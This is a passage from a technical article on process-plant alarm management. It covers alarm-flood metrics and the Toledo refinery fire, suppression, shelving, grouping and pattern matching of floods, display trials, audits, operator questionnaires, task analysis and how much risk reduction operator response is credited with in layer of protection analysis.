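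The length of a flood depends on the definition. In the simplest version, each ten-minute period with more than ten alarms is a flood. Under EEMUA's rule, a flood starts with such a period and continues until one has fewer than five. If four consecutive periods have 12, 8, 7 and 4 alarms, the flood lasts ten minutes by the simplest definition and 30 minutes by EEMUA's. Fixed periods can also miss a flood. If nine alarms arrive in the last two minutes of one period and nine in the first two minutes of the next, the operator has received 18 alarms in four minutes, but neither period counts as a flood.

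Long-standing alarms are hard to count. Software that calculates an alarm's duration from the log needs both its start and its end, so it can miss an alarm that began before the reporting period or is still active afterwards. Operators can also lower the count by suppressing alarms without fixing the faults. VanCamp therefore recommends reviewing the list of suppressed alarms together with the count.

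All these metrics measure what the alarm system sends to the operator. In *Quality vs. quantity of alarm messages*, Dorgo, Tandari and colleagues (2021) sorted the published data-based metrics into seven categories and found that only a small fraction consider what operators do in response. They warn that this imbalance could lead companies to remove too many alarms. A plant that deleted useful alarms along with the chatter would improve its average and peak alarm rates and its share of time in flood. As an alternative, the researchers assessed how informative the alarms in a refinery's alkylation unit were, and whether operators could act on them, before and after rationalisation.

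A log of operator actions can provide a simple measure of this kind. In a 20-minute sample that Stauffer describes, operators acknowledged all eight new alarms but acted on only two. The rate of four alarms per ten minutes was twice the ISA maximum, but the six alarms that led to no action are the more useful finding. Either most of them needed no response or the operators failed to give one, and someone has to look at each alarm to find out which. The log also does not show whether the actions taken were correct, so a plant needs separate evidence of how often its operators make mistakes.

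### Seven hours in one stretch

The CSB criticized the target recommended in ISA-18.2, which is for an alarm system to spend less than about 1% of the time in flood, measured over at least 30 days. Over 30 days, or 720 hours, this allows about 7.2 hours of flood. A plant could therefore meet the target even if one operator faced a seven-hour flood in a single shift every month.

The measure also does not reflect how severe a flood is. A period with 11 alarms counts the same as one with 281, the peak on the evening of the Toledo fire.

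The refinery's own figures show how much a month can dilute a single day:

| Period in 2022 | Average alarms per hour | Ten-minute periods with more than 10 alarms |
|---|---|---|
| January | 4.85 | 0.18% |
| July (restart after maintenance) | 31.17 | 13.13% |
| August (partial shutdown and restart) | 15.39 | 3.94% |
| 19 September | 9.46 | 0.69% |
| 20 September (the fire) | 254.50 | 68.75% |

A month with 29 days like an average January day and one like 20 September, including the alarms after the fire, would average about 13 alarms an hour. About 2.5% of its ten-minute periods would have more than ten alarms. Both figures miss the targets in VanCamp's table, but neither reaches the action limit, so a manager who waited for that limit would do nothing about a month that included a fatal fire.

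Monthly figures can still be useful. July's were far outside the targets, and BP's guidance classed them as "challenging", a level that called for weekly reviews and an action plan. The restart after maintenance was an obvious explanation for the high figures, but it was also a chance to see how the console's alarms behaved during a disturbance. The guidance also classed more than 50 alarms in any ten minutes as challenging, and the console was above that level for four hours on the day of the fire.

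ISA-18.2 already advises companies to analyse individual floods, but it sets no targets for them. The CSB asked ISA to add performance targets for four measures:

- the number of floods
- the duration of each flood
- the number of alarms in each flood
- the peak alarm rate in each flood

At a minimum, the CSB wanted a target for the peak alarm rate that would require companies to improve their alarms if they exceeded it. It separately recommended that the refinery adopt EEMUA's limits for the period after an upset. The CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* records that the refinery did so, and the CSB closed that recommendation in December 2024.

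The recommendation to ISA remains open. According to the CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025), ISA said it intended to carry out the recommendation and supplied a plan and timetable. On 13 May 2025 the CSB voted to class the recommendation as "Open – Acceptable Response or Alternate Response", which means the planned action would meet the recommendation's aim once ISA completes it. The CSB's *Recent Recommendation Status Updates* showed no later change as of autumn 2026.

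ISA will have to choose among numbers that differ in strictness. The ASM Consortium's threshold of 50 alarms in ten minutes is well above the 30 at which LSU's professionals began to fall behind with no other work to do. At 26 seconds each, 50 alarms would take more than 21 minutes to answer. The threshold might be a sensible trigger for a review after an upset, but a plant that stayed just below it could still give an operator twice as many alarms as one person can answer.

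## Suppressing, shelving and grouping alarms during a flood

When a large compressor trips, the operator can receive more alarms than anyone could answer. *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* (Chemical Processing, 2021) describes a simulated ethylene plant in which a tripped refrigeration compressor set off about 250 alarms. LSU's professionals needed 26 seconds per alarm at their busiest. At that rate, answering all 250 would take nearly two hours.

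Rationalisation leaves most alarms in a flood in place, so engineers suppress, combine or postpone them during an upset. *Data-driven Methods for Industrial Alarm Flood Analysis* (Lai, 2017) lists five alarms that usually follow a compressor trip: low speed, low oil pressure, high suction (inlet) pressure, low discharge (outlet) pressure and low motor current.

### Alarms that depend on the plant's state

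State-based alarming changes alarm setpoints, priorities or suppression according to what the plant is doing. For example, while a compressor is running, low discharge pressure may indicate a leak or a damaged machine, but once it has stopped, the pressure is bound to be low. The DCS could therefore suppress the alarms for low speed, low discharge pressure and low motor current when it detects both zero speed and an open motor breaker. It would restore them after a restart, once the machine has had time to reach normal speed.

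*Synopsis* (Campbell Brown, 1997), a BP engineer's notes from a meeting on alarm floods, reports very different results from one supplier's software. When a fired heater tripped, the software cut the number of alarms over 45 minutes from 176 to 14. In a trial at BP's Grangemouth refinery, it cut alarms by only 18% in one trip and 23.5% in another. The supplier presented the heater example and BP presented the Grangemouth trial, so the lower figures are probably a better guide to what a first attempt will achieve.

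The method fails if the DCS gets the state wrong. For example, if the rule used only the speed sensor and that sensor failed at zero, the DCS would suppress the low-pressure alarm on a running compressor.

### Suppressing known consequences

The trip also disturbs equipment that is still running. Gas backs up in the vessel that feeds the compressor, which raises the suction pressure and sets off a high-pressure alarm. The vessel has not changed state, but engineers know that a trip causes this alarm, so they can write a rule that suppresses it for, say, ten minutes after each trip. A similar rule can remove a tank's high-level alarm once its high-high alarm is active.

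However, an expected alarm can have an unexpected cause. If the valve that should release the surplus gas sticks, the suction pressure keeps rising and the rule hides the first sign of trouble. One precaution is to suppress only the high alarm and leave the high-high alarm active.

The low oil pressure alarm is harder to suppress safely. If the compressor drives its own oil pump, the pressure falls when the compressor stops. But a loss of oil could also have caused the trip, and an operator who never saw the alarm might restart the compressor without oil. A safer rule would suppress the alarm only if it came after the trip, and restore it before a restart.

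### One alarm for a group

With grouping, the DCS annunciates a single alarm, such as "compressor fault", when any alarm in a defined group becomes active, and sends the individual alarms to a secondary list. Grouping works particularly well for duplicated equipment. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, which has four parallel sets of reactor protection equipment, engineers found that giving each cause one alarm would reduce 696 alarms to 233.

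A group alarm can hide a second fault. If low oil pressure has already set it off and the compressor then starts to vibrate, a simple group alarm gives no new signal. Engineers can make it sound again for each new member, but this brings back part of the flood. According to Campbell Brown, grouping had little support among Sizewell's operators, who were used to a high level of alarm activity and resisted reductions.

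Sizewell combined grouping with shelving and with logic that moved some alarms to an "information" class depending on the plant's state. The main class averaged about 730 alarms a day, compared with an estimated 6,500 without these measures. But the information class averaged another 5,970 a day, so the station had mostly reclassified alarms rather than eliminated them.

### Shelving

Shelving leaves the decision to the operator. If the compressor's oil pressure hovers around its setpoint and the alarm returns every few seconds, the operator can shelve it for a while and deal with the other alarms. The danger, as at Toledo, is that the operator decides based on what they believe at that moment, which may be wrong.

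Software can also shelve alarms automatically. At Drax, a British power station, the control system shelved an alarm for 20 minutes if it occurred ten times in five minutes. If the alarm repeated that often in the 20 minutes after its return, the system shelved it for twice as long, and so on up to 640 minutes. A shelved alarm changed colour on the list, and a journal recorded every occurrence. The limits of ten alarms and five minutes were based on experience, not formal analysis.

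Drax's rule would have shelved Toledo's most useful alarm, for high flow from the gas plant, in less than half a minute when it was repeating at its fastest. That might have helped, because one coloured line is easier to read than a stream of repeats. But an alarm shelved for 640 minutes, almost 11 hours, could stay silent through a whole shift.

National Power, which ran Drax, had another remedy that did not suppress any alarms. When an alarm repeated, the system annunciated it again at its existing place in the list, so it did not push other alarms off the screen.

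### Recognising a flood from the past

Most of these rules require an engineer to work out in advance what a trip will do. An expert system for a blast furnace at the Port Kembala steelworks in Australia compared incoming alarms with sequences that people had to define in advance. It could identify about 800 root causes and warn the operator before a sequence was complete. Newer software instead compares a flood with earlier ones in the plant's own alarm log.

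One common method adapts the Smith-Waterman algorithm, which biologists use to find similar stretches in two DNA or protein sequences. Cheng and colleagues modified it for alarms in 2013, and Lai built on their version. The main change is to allow a different order when alarms occur close together, since small process differences can easily reverse them.

Suppose that the log contains one compressor trip and another flood has just begun. The times, in seconds, are invented:

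| Past flood | Time | New flood | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low speed | 0 | Low speed | 0 |
| Low oil pressure | 4 | Low oil pressure | 5 |
| High suction pressure | 10 | High tank level | 9 |
| Low discharge pressure | 12 | Low discharge pressure | 14 |
| Low motor current | 20 | High suction pressure | 15 |
| | | Low motor current | 22 |

The new flood includes an unrelated tank alarm, and the two pressure alarms have changed places. The software first scores every possible pair of one past alarm and one new alarm:

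weight = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

score = weight × (1 − μ) + μ

For two alarms of the same type, d is zero and the score is 1. For two different types, d is the shortest time between those types within either flood. The constant σ sets how close together alarms must be for their order not to matter, and μ is the penalty for a mismatch. With σ at 2 seconds and μ at −1, the high suction pressure alarm from the past flood and the low discharge pressure alarm from the new one score 0.765, because those two types came one second apart in the new flood. Types that came far apart in both floods score close to −1.

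The software then fills in a table, with the past alarms as rows and the new ones as columns. Each cell holds the best total for any alignment that ends there:

H(i, j) = the largest of:

- H(i − 1, j − 1) + score(i, j), which pairs the two alarms
- H(i − 1, j) − 0.4, which skips a past alarm
- H(i, j − 1) − 0.4, which skips a new alarm
- 0, which starts again

| | Low speed | Low oil | Tank level | Low discharge | High suction | Low current |
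|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low speed | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Low oil | 0.60 | 2.00 | 1.60 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| High suction | 0.20 | 1.60 | 1.20 | 2.36 | 2.20 | 1.80 |
| Low discharge | 0 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 2.20 | 3.13 | 2.73 |
| Low current | 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.80 | 2.73 | 4.13 |

The highest total is 4.13. Tracing back from it gives an alignment that matches the first two alarms, skips the tank alarm with a penalty of 0.4, pairs the two pressure alarms in swapped order, and matches the last alarm. Two identical floods of five alarms would score 5. If the software required the same order, the total would be only 2.80, because it would have to skip three alarms instead of one.

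Each new alarm adds one column, so the software can update the score during the flood without starting again. But an early score is ambiguous. After two alarms the best total is 2.00, and any other past flood that began with low speed and low oil pressure would score the same.

Floods can recur with largely the same alarms. Lai extracted 359 floods from 336 days of records at a chemical plant and found three such similar floods, in October, December and February. Parvez (2023), in *Development of Data-Driven Methods for Alarm Flood Monitoring and Analysis*, applied a ranking method to refinery data. In one example, the software selected 11 similar past floods as soon as a new one began, and revised the ranking nine minutes later, after eight more alarms.

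### How early a match is possible

Manca and Fay, in *Convolutional kernel-based classification of industrial alarm floods* (2024), compared five ways of identifying an upset from its alarms, using 310 alarm sequences in 14 classes from a well-known simulation of a chemical plant. They did not test the Smith-Waterman method itself, but they criticise it for penalising floods with different numbers of alarms and for being slow to compute.

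| What the method compares | Median share identified correctly, whole sequence |
|---|---|
| How alarms switch on and off over time (Manca and Fay's method) | 100% |
| Which alarms occurred | 92% |
| When each alarm first occurred, with more weight on early ones | 87% |
| Which alarms were active together | 80% |
| How often and how early each alarm occurred | 77% |

These figures are for complete sequences, when the answer is less useful to an operator. After ten minutes, the best four methods identified only 63% to 66% of sequences correctly, and their accuracy peaked between 60 and 120 minutes. The operators at Toledo had about ten minutes, so a match that became reliable after an hour would have come much too late.

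The simulated plant had relatively few alarms, and some upsets differed only in how they developed later. A compressor trip that produces 250 alarms might be recognisable sooner. But chattering alarms, which the simulation did not include, would make matching harder in a real plant.

The software must also detect when a flood is unlike any in its records. To test this, Manca and Fay removed each class of flood in turn from the training data. With the best threshold, their method averaged 94.7% across two tasks, identifying known classes and detecting new ones. The average over all thresholds was 87.9%. The higher figure is optimistic because a plant must choose its threshold before seeing the next upset.

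Lai suggests using a match to warn the operator of what is coming or to suppress the alarms that normally follow. Only the warning seems sensible at the accuracy available after ten minutes. A wrong warning wastes some of the operator's time, but suppressing alarms after a wrong match could hide a fault the plant has never had.

### Tiles, lists, diagrams and timelines

Another approach is to keep the alarms and arrange them better. Stanton and Stammers compared three displays with 54 psychology students, who imagined they were running an automated supermarket. Each student used one display for one task: recording the order of alarms, marking their location on a map, or recognising a pattern of alarms among 16 options.

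Students recorded the order of alarms most accurately from a text list and their location most accurately from a diagram. For patterns, they were as accurate with a panel of fixed tiles as with the list, and faster. A control room operator needs all three kinds of information, so no single display was best for the whole job.

Alarms listed in the correct order can still mislead an operator. In Stanton's example, a leaking tank feeds a pump, and the size of the leak and the setpoints determine whether the tank's low-level alarm comes before or after the pump's low-flow alarm. An operator who assumes that the first alarm identifies the cause will sometimes start looking in the wrong place.

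Chronological lists have a more basic problem in a flood, because alarms move down the page while the operator is reading them and soon disappear. Chemical Processing's *Plant Assesses Alarm Displays* describes a timeline display intended to fix this. Each area of the plant has its own row of alarm icons, with the newest on the right. After a compressor trip, the operator would see a cluster of alarms in the compressor's row, then later alarms in neighbouring rows. Selecting a row limits the detailed list below to that area.

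### Was it the display or the training?

*Addressing alarm flood situations in the process industries* (Laberge, Bullemer and colleagues, 2014) tested this timeline against a traditional list with 24 certified operators. Operators who used the timeline with a formal response strategy identified more process events and gave fewer false responses than those who used the list.

The researchers' magazine article describes a wider series of trials at Sasol's Secunda plants in South Africa, with 45 operators and three displays. The floods lasted eight to ten minutes and averaged 110 alarms per ten minutes, from about 30 different sources. Operators had to point out where each problem was, which alarms indicated it and what was wrong, but they did not have to control the plant.

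In a two-hour session, every operator learned to choose an area from the overview, show only that area's alarms, look for a pattern, respond, and then acknowledge the whole group. Operators who followed this strategy more closely did better with all three displays, and the benefit was larger with the timeline than with the list.

Many operators, however, went back to their old habits. They left all the alarms in one list and ignored the overview, which made the three displays almost equivalent. Some thought they were doing better this way because they did not know about the alarms they had missed. The training had included no feedback on their performance.

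A new display therefore did little for operators who kept using it like the old one. The value of the training is less certain because there was no untrained group for comparison. Operators who followed the strategy may also have been more capable to begin with, which would make the strategy look more effective than it was.

Sasol then installed the timeline in a control room for three months. At one console half the operators chose it over the list, and at the other all of them did. This is encouraging, but operators may prefer a display that barely improves their performance. In the LSU research, 80% of the professionals preferred a list grouped by priority, according to Chemical Processing, although it improved their response times only slightly.

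### Fewer alarms, but no less flaring

The Center for Operator Performance tested whether state-based alarming and automation help the plant as well as the operator. Eleven operators from a Canadian ethylene plant dealt with a refrigeration compressor trip in a detailed simulator. As they isolated the plant, one valve stayed open although the screen showed it as closed, and they had to find it while handling the trip.

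Each operator completed four scenarios, one for each combination of two alarm systems and two levels of automation. The unrationalised system produced about 250 alarms, and the state-based system about five. "Safe park" software, which automatically moves the plant to a safe condition, reduced the operator's control moves from about 120 to eight.

The researchers measured workload with a questionnaire. They also added up the gas sent to the flare between the first alarm and the moment the operator identified the faulty valve:

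| Change | Reported workload | Gas flared |
|---|---|---|
| State-based alarms instead of unrationalised alarms | Lower | About the same |
| Safe park instead of manual control | Lower | Lower |

Removing 98% of the alarms made the job feel easier but did not reduce flaring. The amount flared depended partly on how long the operator took to find the valve, so this suggests that fewer alarms did not help them find it much sooner. As at Milford Haven, the screen showed the wrong valve position, and removing alarms would not correct that. Safe park took over most of the routine work, which probably left the operator more time to look for the fault.

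According to the article's conclusion, advanced alarming and automation reduced response time, workload and flaring by 35% to 70%, but the reduction in flaring came from the automation alone. The flaring comparison somewhat favoured safe park, because the site had used it for years, while the five-alarm display was new. With only 11 operators, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit from the alarms. Everyone also knew beforehand that a valve would fail, which they would not know in a real upset.

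### The alarm that nobody expected

The main objection to suppression is that designers cannot foresee every upset and may hide an alarm that operators need. Stanton and colleagues add that apparently redundant alarms can help operators follow a disturbance and diagnose it. If software removes them, operators have to search other displays for the same information.

A 1989 study by Sanquist and Fujita tested an advanced display that used colour coding and logic to cut alarms by 80%. Operators took more control actions and needed longer to bring the situation under control. Sanquist and Fujita thought this might reflect better diagnosis, but a longer recovery is hard to count as a success. The colour coding changed at the same time, so the alarm suppression may not have caused these results. An earlier study by Baker and colleagues also found no improvement from logical alarm reduction.

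Stanton and colleagues asked 45 people to pick out target messages from a scrolling list while doing a second task. People did better when messages came every four or eight seconds than when they came every second. Whether 2%, 6% or 10% of the messages were targets made no significant difference, but with only five people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect. If the result is right, suppression helps mainly by slowing the flood, and engineers should start with repeated alarms, since removing them slows the flood and loses little information.

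Operators also appear to need only some of the alarms. Stanton and colleagues recount an experiment by Duncan in which a skilled operator faced seven simultaneous alarms, never seemed to use more than four, and often used only one. This is difficult to design for because the useful alarm can change with the fault.

Several safeguards keep the information available. Sizewell demoted alarms to another class, and Drax marked shelved alarms and limited how long they stayed shelved. A plant can also keep every alarm and rank it by importance. Researchers at Halden in Norway used a simulator to compare this approach with suppression. EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, describes software that highlights unusual alarms after a trip without removing any information. Engineers can use a simulator and past alarm logs to learn which alarms are common to many upsets. If the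 compressor's five usual alarms appear with a sixth that has never followed a trip before, the software highlights the sixth. Engineers don't have to foresee that particular fault, but the operator still receives every alarm in the flood.

The absence of an expected event can be as informative as an unusual alarm. Rolls-Royce and Associates developed a monitoring system for nuclear submarines that used about 1,750 rules to select relevant alarms. According to Campbell Brown, it also reported when an expected event had not happened. After a compressor trip, such a system could suppress the expected low discharge pressure alarm but alert the operator if the pressure did not fall. In the ethylene simulation, checking that flow had stopped after the valve was supposed to close might have revealed that the valve was still open, provided that the plant had a working flow meter in the right place.

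## Evaluating an alarm system by audit, questionnaire and task analysis

Engineers can evaluate an alarm system by checking it against published guidance, asking operators which alarms they find useful, or working through the response to one alarm step by step. In safety studies, they also estimate the probability that an operator will fail to respond. None of these methods involves observing operators in a real emergency, and few plants can trip a compressor on purpose to test them, so the results are at best estimates of how much the alarms would help.

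### Auditing the design

An audit compares an alarm system with a checklist of good practice. Bockelmann, Nickel and Nachreiner (2017), in *Alarmmanagement*, audited 15 alarm systems in 14 German control rooms. Seven systems were in the chemical industry, six in energy and two in food production.

The checklist had 148 items, drawn from IEC 62682, EEMUA 191 and other guidance. Assessors marked most items green (good), yellow (acceptable, but could be better) or red (deficient), and answered the rest yes or no. They read documents, watched operators at work, interviewed staff and measured sound levels. Where they could, they relied on records rather than opinions, for example by taking the average alarm rate from the plant's logs instead of asking operators to estimate it.

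Two work psychologists assessed every system independently, on different days. Each visit took seven to ten hours and usually included a shift change, so that the findings did not depend on one operator's habits.

No system met every recommendation. Depending on the system, the psychologists judged 38% to 76% of the items deficient and only 9% to 34% good. The worst results concerned training, priorities, continuous improvement and guidance for operators:

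| Subject | What the audit found |
|---|---|
| Training | No control room gave systematic training in handling alarms and critical situations. Two had simulators that nobody had yet used |
| Priorities | Only about a third of the systems ranked alarms properly by importance and urgency |
| Alarm philosophy | Three of the 15 systems had a written one, and it usually fell short of the guidance |
| Help with diagnosis | Operators usually had only a one-line message to work from |
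| Suppression | Where staff could suppress alarms by hand, no system restored them automatically after a set time |
| Review | Few control rooms analysed their alarms regularly, and none had ever audited its alarm management |

The screens were better than the management of the alarm systems. They generally used colours consistently and loaded in under a second. But some plants used red both for alarms and for the pipes carrying a particular substance, which makes an alarm easy to overlook.

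Spending a day in the control room also revealed habits that an alarm log would miss. Staff at some plants recorded suppressed alarms on slips of paper at the console. Several operators admitted to acknowledging alarms "blind" when too many arrived. Some silenced the horn, dealt with the fault using the plant schematics, and looked at the alarm list only when the plant was calm again. For these operators, the order and priority of alarms in the list could make little difference during an upset.

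The percentages need careful interpretation. If a system had no priorities, Bockelmann and colleagues also marked it down on the detailed questions about how it assigned priorities. That is reasonable, because otherwise a plant with no priorities would score better than one with imperfect priorities, but it counts one missing feature as several deficiencies. All items also had equal weight, so two plants could have the same score even if one had neglected its most critical alarms and the other only minor details.

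The sample probably makes the industry look better than it is. Companies volunteered, and those that expected poor results had good reason not to take part, especially since the statutory accident insurers were funding the study. Plants with major-accident hazards did barely better than the others.

### Who does the audit matters

The researchers also had the plants' own engineers and safety staff complete the checklist, and these assessors tended to be more lenient than the psychologists. To measure agreement, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

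kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two assessors agree on 80% of items when they would agree on 40% by chance, kappa is 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. Kappa between the two psychologists was above 0.60 for ten of the 15 systems. In the 44 comparisons between a psychologist and a plant assessor, kappa never exceeded 0.60, and in 28 it was 0.40 or lower.

The psychologists had helped to write the checklist and had used it many times, while the plant staff were using it for the first time. Some plant assessors may also have been responsible for the system they were judging. A company that audits itself may therefore give itself a better score than an outsider would. It can still learn a lot from the audit, and in an earlier trial of the checklist some plant staff made improvements on their own initiative.

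Many plants fall short of guidance that has existed for years. Staff told the researchers that they looked after the alarm system alongside other jobs, that managers did not appreciate the risk, and that nothing would be done until something went wrong. Some companies also avoided keeping certain records because employee representatives feared that managers would use them to judge individual operators. The missing records limit what anyone can learn about how operators respond.

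An audit cannot establish that operators perform well. In this audit, the assessors could see whether a variable had both a high and a high-high alarm, but not whether the two setpoints were far enough apart for the operator to act before the second alarm. A plant could also write an alarm philosophy and change several items from red to green without its operators finding faults any sooner.

### Asking operators about each alarm

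In *Alarming performance*, Bransby and Jenkinson (1998) presented their survey for HSE of alarm management in chemical and power plants. They argued in the full report that an alarm system exists "to make things happen inside the operator's head, not inside some computer system". An appendix to that report, "How many alarms are useful?", contains a questionnaire for finding out whether an alarm system does this.

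This became known as the Alarm Usefulness Questionnaire. Atkinson (2015), in *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms*, describes how it works. During a shift, the operator writes down each alarm and puts it into one of five categories. In effect, the operator answers these questions:

| Question about the alarm | Category | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Did I have to do something about it? | Action | 1 |
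| Did I have to check something? | Check | 2 |
| Was it worth knowing, although I did nothing? | Noted | 3 |
| Was it hardly any use? | Little use | 4 |
| Was it a nuisance? | Nuisance | 5 |

Atkinson used these codes for his statistics. Bransby and Jenkinson gave each category a weight and combined the answers into a single score for the plant, with lower scores meaning more useful alarms. They called their weights "fairly arbitrary" but good enough for comparisons.

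Averaging the codes in the table into a single score can hide poor alarms. A plant with ten alarms that each need a check averages 2.0, and so does a plant with seven alarms that need action, two of little use and one nuisance. The second plant should probably remove three of its alarms, while the first may not need to remove any.

Bransby and Jenkinson used the results to compare plants. Their scores supported the idea that computer-based alarm systems produce more spurious alarms than hard-wired panels, although Atkinson points out that the scores were close. They also suggested that some plants could remove the alarms that operators rated as nuisances or of little use.

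In 1999 the first edition of EEMUA 191 added a target score of less than 2.0, which it described as a suggestion based on industrial experience. Later editions kept the target but had dropped this caveat by 2013. According to Atkinson, a consultant at ABB, hardly anyone had checked in that time whether different operators would rate the same alarm similarly.

He tested this during refresher training at a British process plant. Qualified operators with at least three years' experience worked through one of two simulated upsets, each lasting about 90 minutes, and rated every alarm. Thirteen operators rated the same 28 alarms in one scenario, and six rated 23 in the other.

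The 13 operators agreed on very little. Atkinson measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none beyond chance. It treats "action" versus "check" as a smaller disagreement than "action" versus "nuisance". Alpha was 0.175 and 0.196 for the two scenarios. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 for tentative conclusions and 0.80 when mistakes would be serious. All 13 operators thought that one alarm in the first scenario needed action. For another alarm, two chose "action", three "check", three "noted" and five "little use".

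The wording is part of the problem because the categories overlap. An operator who acts on an alarm has normally also noted it and checked something. Operators also received only a page of instructions. Better categories and a little training might help.

But the operators may also have disagreed because the alarms were ambiguous. If five experienced people consider an alarm almost useless and two would act on it, the disagreement is more useful than the average because it shows that somebody should find out the correct response.

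Engineers should not delete an alarm just because one operator called it a nuisance. It is safer to use the questionnaire to choose which alarms to discuss. If a plant uses it before and after a redesign, the same operators should complete it both times, or a change in the score may only reflect different respondents. Even then, the score measures how useful operators think their alarms are. They cannot rate an alarm they never noticed, or one that the plant needs but doesn't have.

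### Working through one critical alarm

Audits and questionnaires cover a whole alarm system, while task analysis is used to examine what the operator has to do at each step for a single alarm and what could go wrong. Hunter, Henderson and Embrey (2015) describe a short version of task analysis, called the Alarm Review Tool, in *Development of an alarm analysis process for use within the process industries*. They developed it because software that counts alarms reveals little about where an operator gets into difficulty.

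The analyst first checks whether the alarm deserves its critical rating. If it does, the analyst agrees or disagrees with each of 35 statements based on EEMUA 191. One statement is that the alarm is "visually distinct from other classes of process alarms and alerts". Each disagreement produces a recommendation. The review takes about 15 minutes per alarm, so 40 critical alarms would take about ten hours.

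The statements follow the operator's response from start to finish. For the petrol tank's high-level alarm, an analyst would want to know the following:

- **Perception:** Can the operator hear the alarm and pick it out on the screen? Hunter and colleagues add a separate stage for whether it stays noticeable as other alarms arrive. At Toledo, 55 alarms reached the console in the seven minutes before anyone radioed about the mix drum.
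- **Diagnosis:** Can the operator quickly see the filling rate, the valve positions and a second level reading? Without the second reading, a faulty gauge may be impossible to rule out.
- **Planning:** Does the operator know when to close the inlet and when to send the petrol to another tank, and does anyone else have to agree?
- **Action:** Can the operator get to the right control without searching through several screens, and will the valve close?

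HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing note for the oil and gas industry, adds that the operator should know when the situation has returned to normal. In this case, the operator should be able to see that the level has stopped rising.

The tool lists weaknesses and gives an Alarm Quality Index, which is 100% if the analyst agrees with every statement. It also gives a figure for each stage. These figures are more useful than the total, because a response is limited by its weakest step and the total can hide that step. If all statements count equally, an alarm that fails only one still scores 97%, even if the failure is that the operator can't reach the valve's controls.

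Hunter and colleagues tried a prototype at three British sites. They reported no evidence that alarms with a higher index get faster or better responses. They also warned that people may become overconfident in their alarms if the tool does not represent the guidance accurately and completely. A full task analysis would look more closely at actual working conditions, but it takes much longer and often needs an outside specialist.

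### Adding up the time

The statements cover the quality of each step but not whether all the steps fit into the time available. For that, an analyst can ask operators to talk through the response at the console, then time each part. Suppose that a tank fills quickly and will overflow ten minutes after its alarm:

| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Notice the alarm and find it in the list | 0.5 |
| Compare the level with the filling rate, check the valves and rule out a faulty gauge | 3 |
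| Choose a response | 1 |
| Find the control, close the inlet and call the pipeline company | 1.5 |
| Wait for the valve to close and the level to stop rising | 2 |
| **Total** | **8** |

On paper, the response succeeds with two minutes to spare. But if the operator is working through other alarms and doesn't get to this one for three minutes, the total becomes 11 minutes, and the tank overflows a minute before the level would have stopped rising. A backlog of only seven alarms would cause that delay, at the 26 seconds per alarm that LSU's professionals needed at their busiest.

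The table also helps the engineer decide what to change. A screen with the filling rate, valve positions and second gauge side by side might cut diagnosis from three minutes to one. The response would then take nine minutes even with the backlog. Giving the alarm a high priority might let the operator deal with it before the backlog, provided most of the alarms waiting have a lower priority. Rewording the alarm message would probably save only a few seconds.

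These times are averages at best. If diagnosis sometimes takes six minutes instead of three, the response will sometimes fail even without a backlog. The analyst should therefore time several operators, including the least experienced, and look at the slowest responses as well as the typical one.

### Giving the operator a 0.1 chance of failure

Companies also have to decide how much protection an alarm provides compared with, say, an automatic trip. Many use layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which multiplies the frequency of a dangerous event by the probability that each safeguard fails to stop it.

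Suppose that a delivery overruns once every ten years, or 0.1 times a year, and that the only safeguard is an operator responding to an alarm. LOPA studies often assume that this response fails one time in ten:

0.1 overruns a year × 0.1 = 0.01 overflows a year

That is one overflow every 100 years. If the operator actually fails half the time, the result is very different:

0.1 overruns a year × 0.5 = 0.05 overflows a year

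In this case, the tank overflows once every 20 years. The plant and its alarm are the same in both cases, so the fivefold difference comes entirely from the assumption about the operator.

Atkinson complains that studies often claim the 0.1 failure probability "without any real justification". That figure may be too optimistic for many control rooms. HSE expects extra training and testing for any alarm that a company credits with reducing the risk of a major accident. If operators have no systematic training in handling alarms, as in the German audit, a company can hardly assume that they will respond correctly nine times in ten.

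The credit also has to cover the equipment that the operator depends on. Suppose that the sensor and annunciator fail on 2% of occasions, the valve on 3% and the operator on 10%. The probability that everything works is:

0.98 × 0.97 × 0.90 = 0.86

The whole function therefore fails about 14% of the time, which is too often to justify the credit. The operator would have to fail only about 5% of the time to bring the function's failures down to 10%.

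The operator must also be independent of the initiating event. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Integrate people into process safety* (2026) points out that an operator's action can be a safeguard in one scenario and the initiating event in another. At Toledo, the operators who received the mix drum's alarm had themselves opened the valve that led to the overflow. HSE's guidance on alarm responses excludes cases in which an operator's failure would start the accident.

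Petro Solutions' *Guideline of human protection layers (IPL)*, from a trade website, lists further conditions. The operator's workload must be reasonable during start-ups and emergencies as well as normal running, the action must be physically possible (a fire might block the way to a valve), and the plant should hold regular drills. These conditions are sensible, but assessors can confirm that they are met without measuring how often operators respond correctly.

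After the Milford Haven explosion, HSE took the stricter position that the ultimate safety of a plant should not depend on an operator's response to an alarm from the control system. Under this rule, a company can still credit the alarm with some risk reduction, as long as something else would prevent a disaster if the operator missed it.

### One figure for quiet shifts and floods

The biggest weakness of a single figure is that operators do not fail at a constant rate. Suppose that they miss 2% of these alarms on a quiet shift and 50% during an alarm flood. If one overrun in five happens during a flood, the average failure rate is:

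0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.116

That is close to the usual assumption. But if the same electrical fault that causes the overrun also upsets the rest of the site, perhaps four overruns in five will come with a flood:

0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.404

The rates are invented, but they illustrate a real problem. An analyst needs to know what else will be happening when this particular alarm goes off, and cannot learn that from an average taken over ordinary shifts.

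The error grows if a study separately credits two alarms that depend on the same operator, as the alarms at Toledo did. If each alarm is given a failure probability of 0.1, multiplying the two gives a 0.01 probability that both fail. But if a busy operator misses both alarms half the time, the true probability is 0.5, which is 50 times the study's figure.

### Methods for estimating human error

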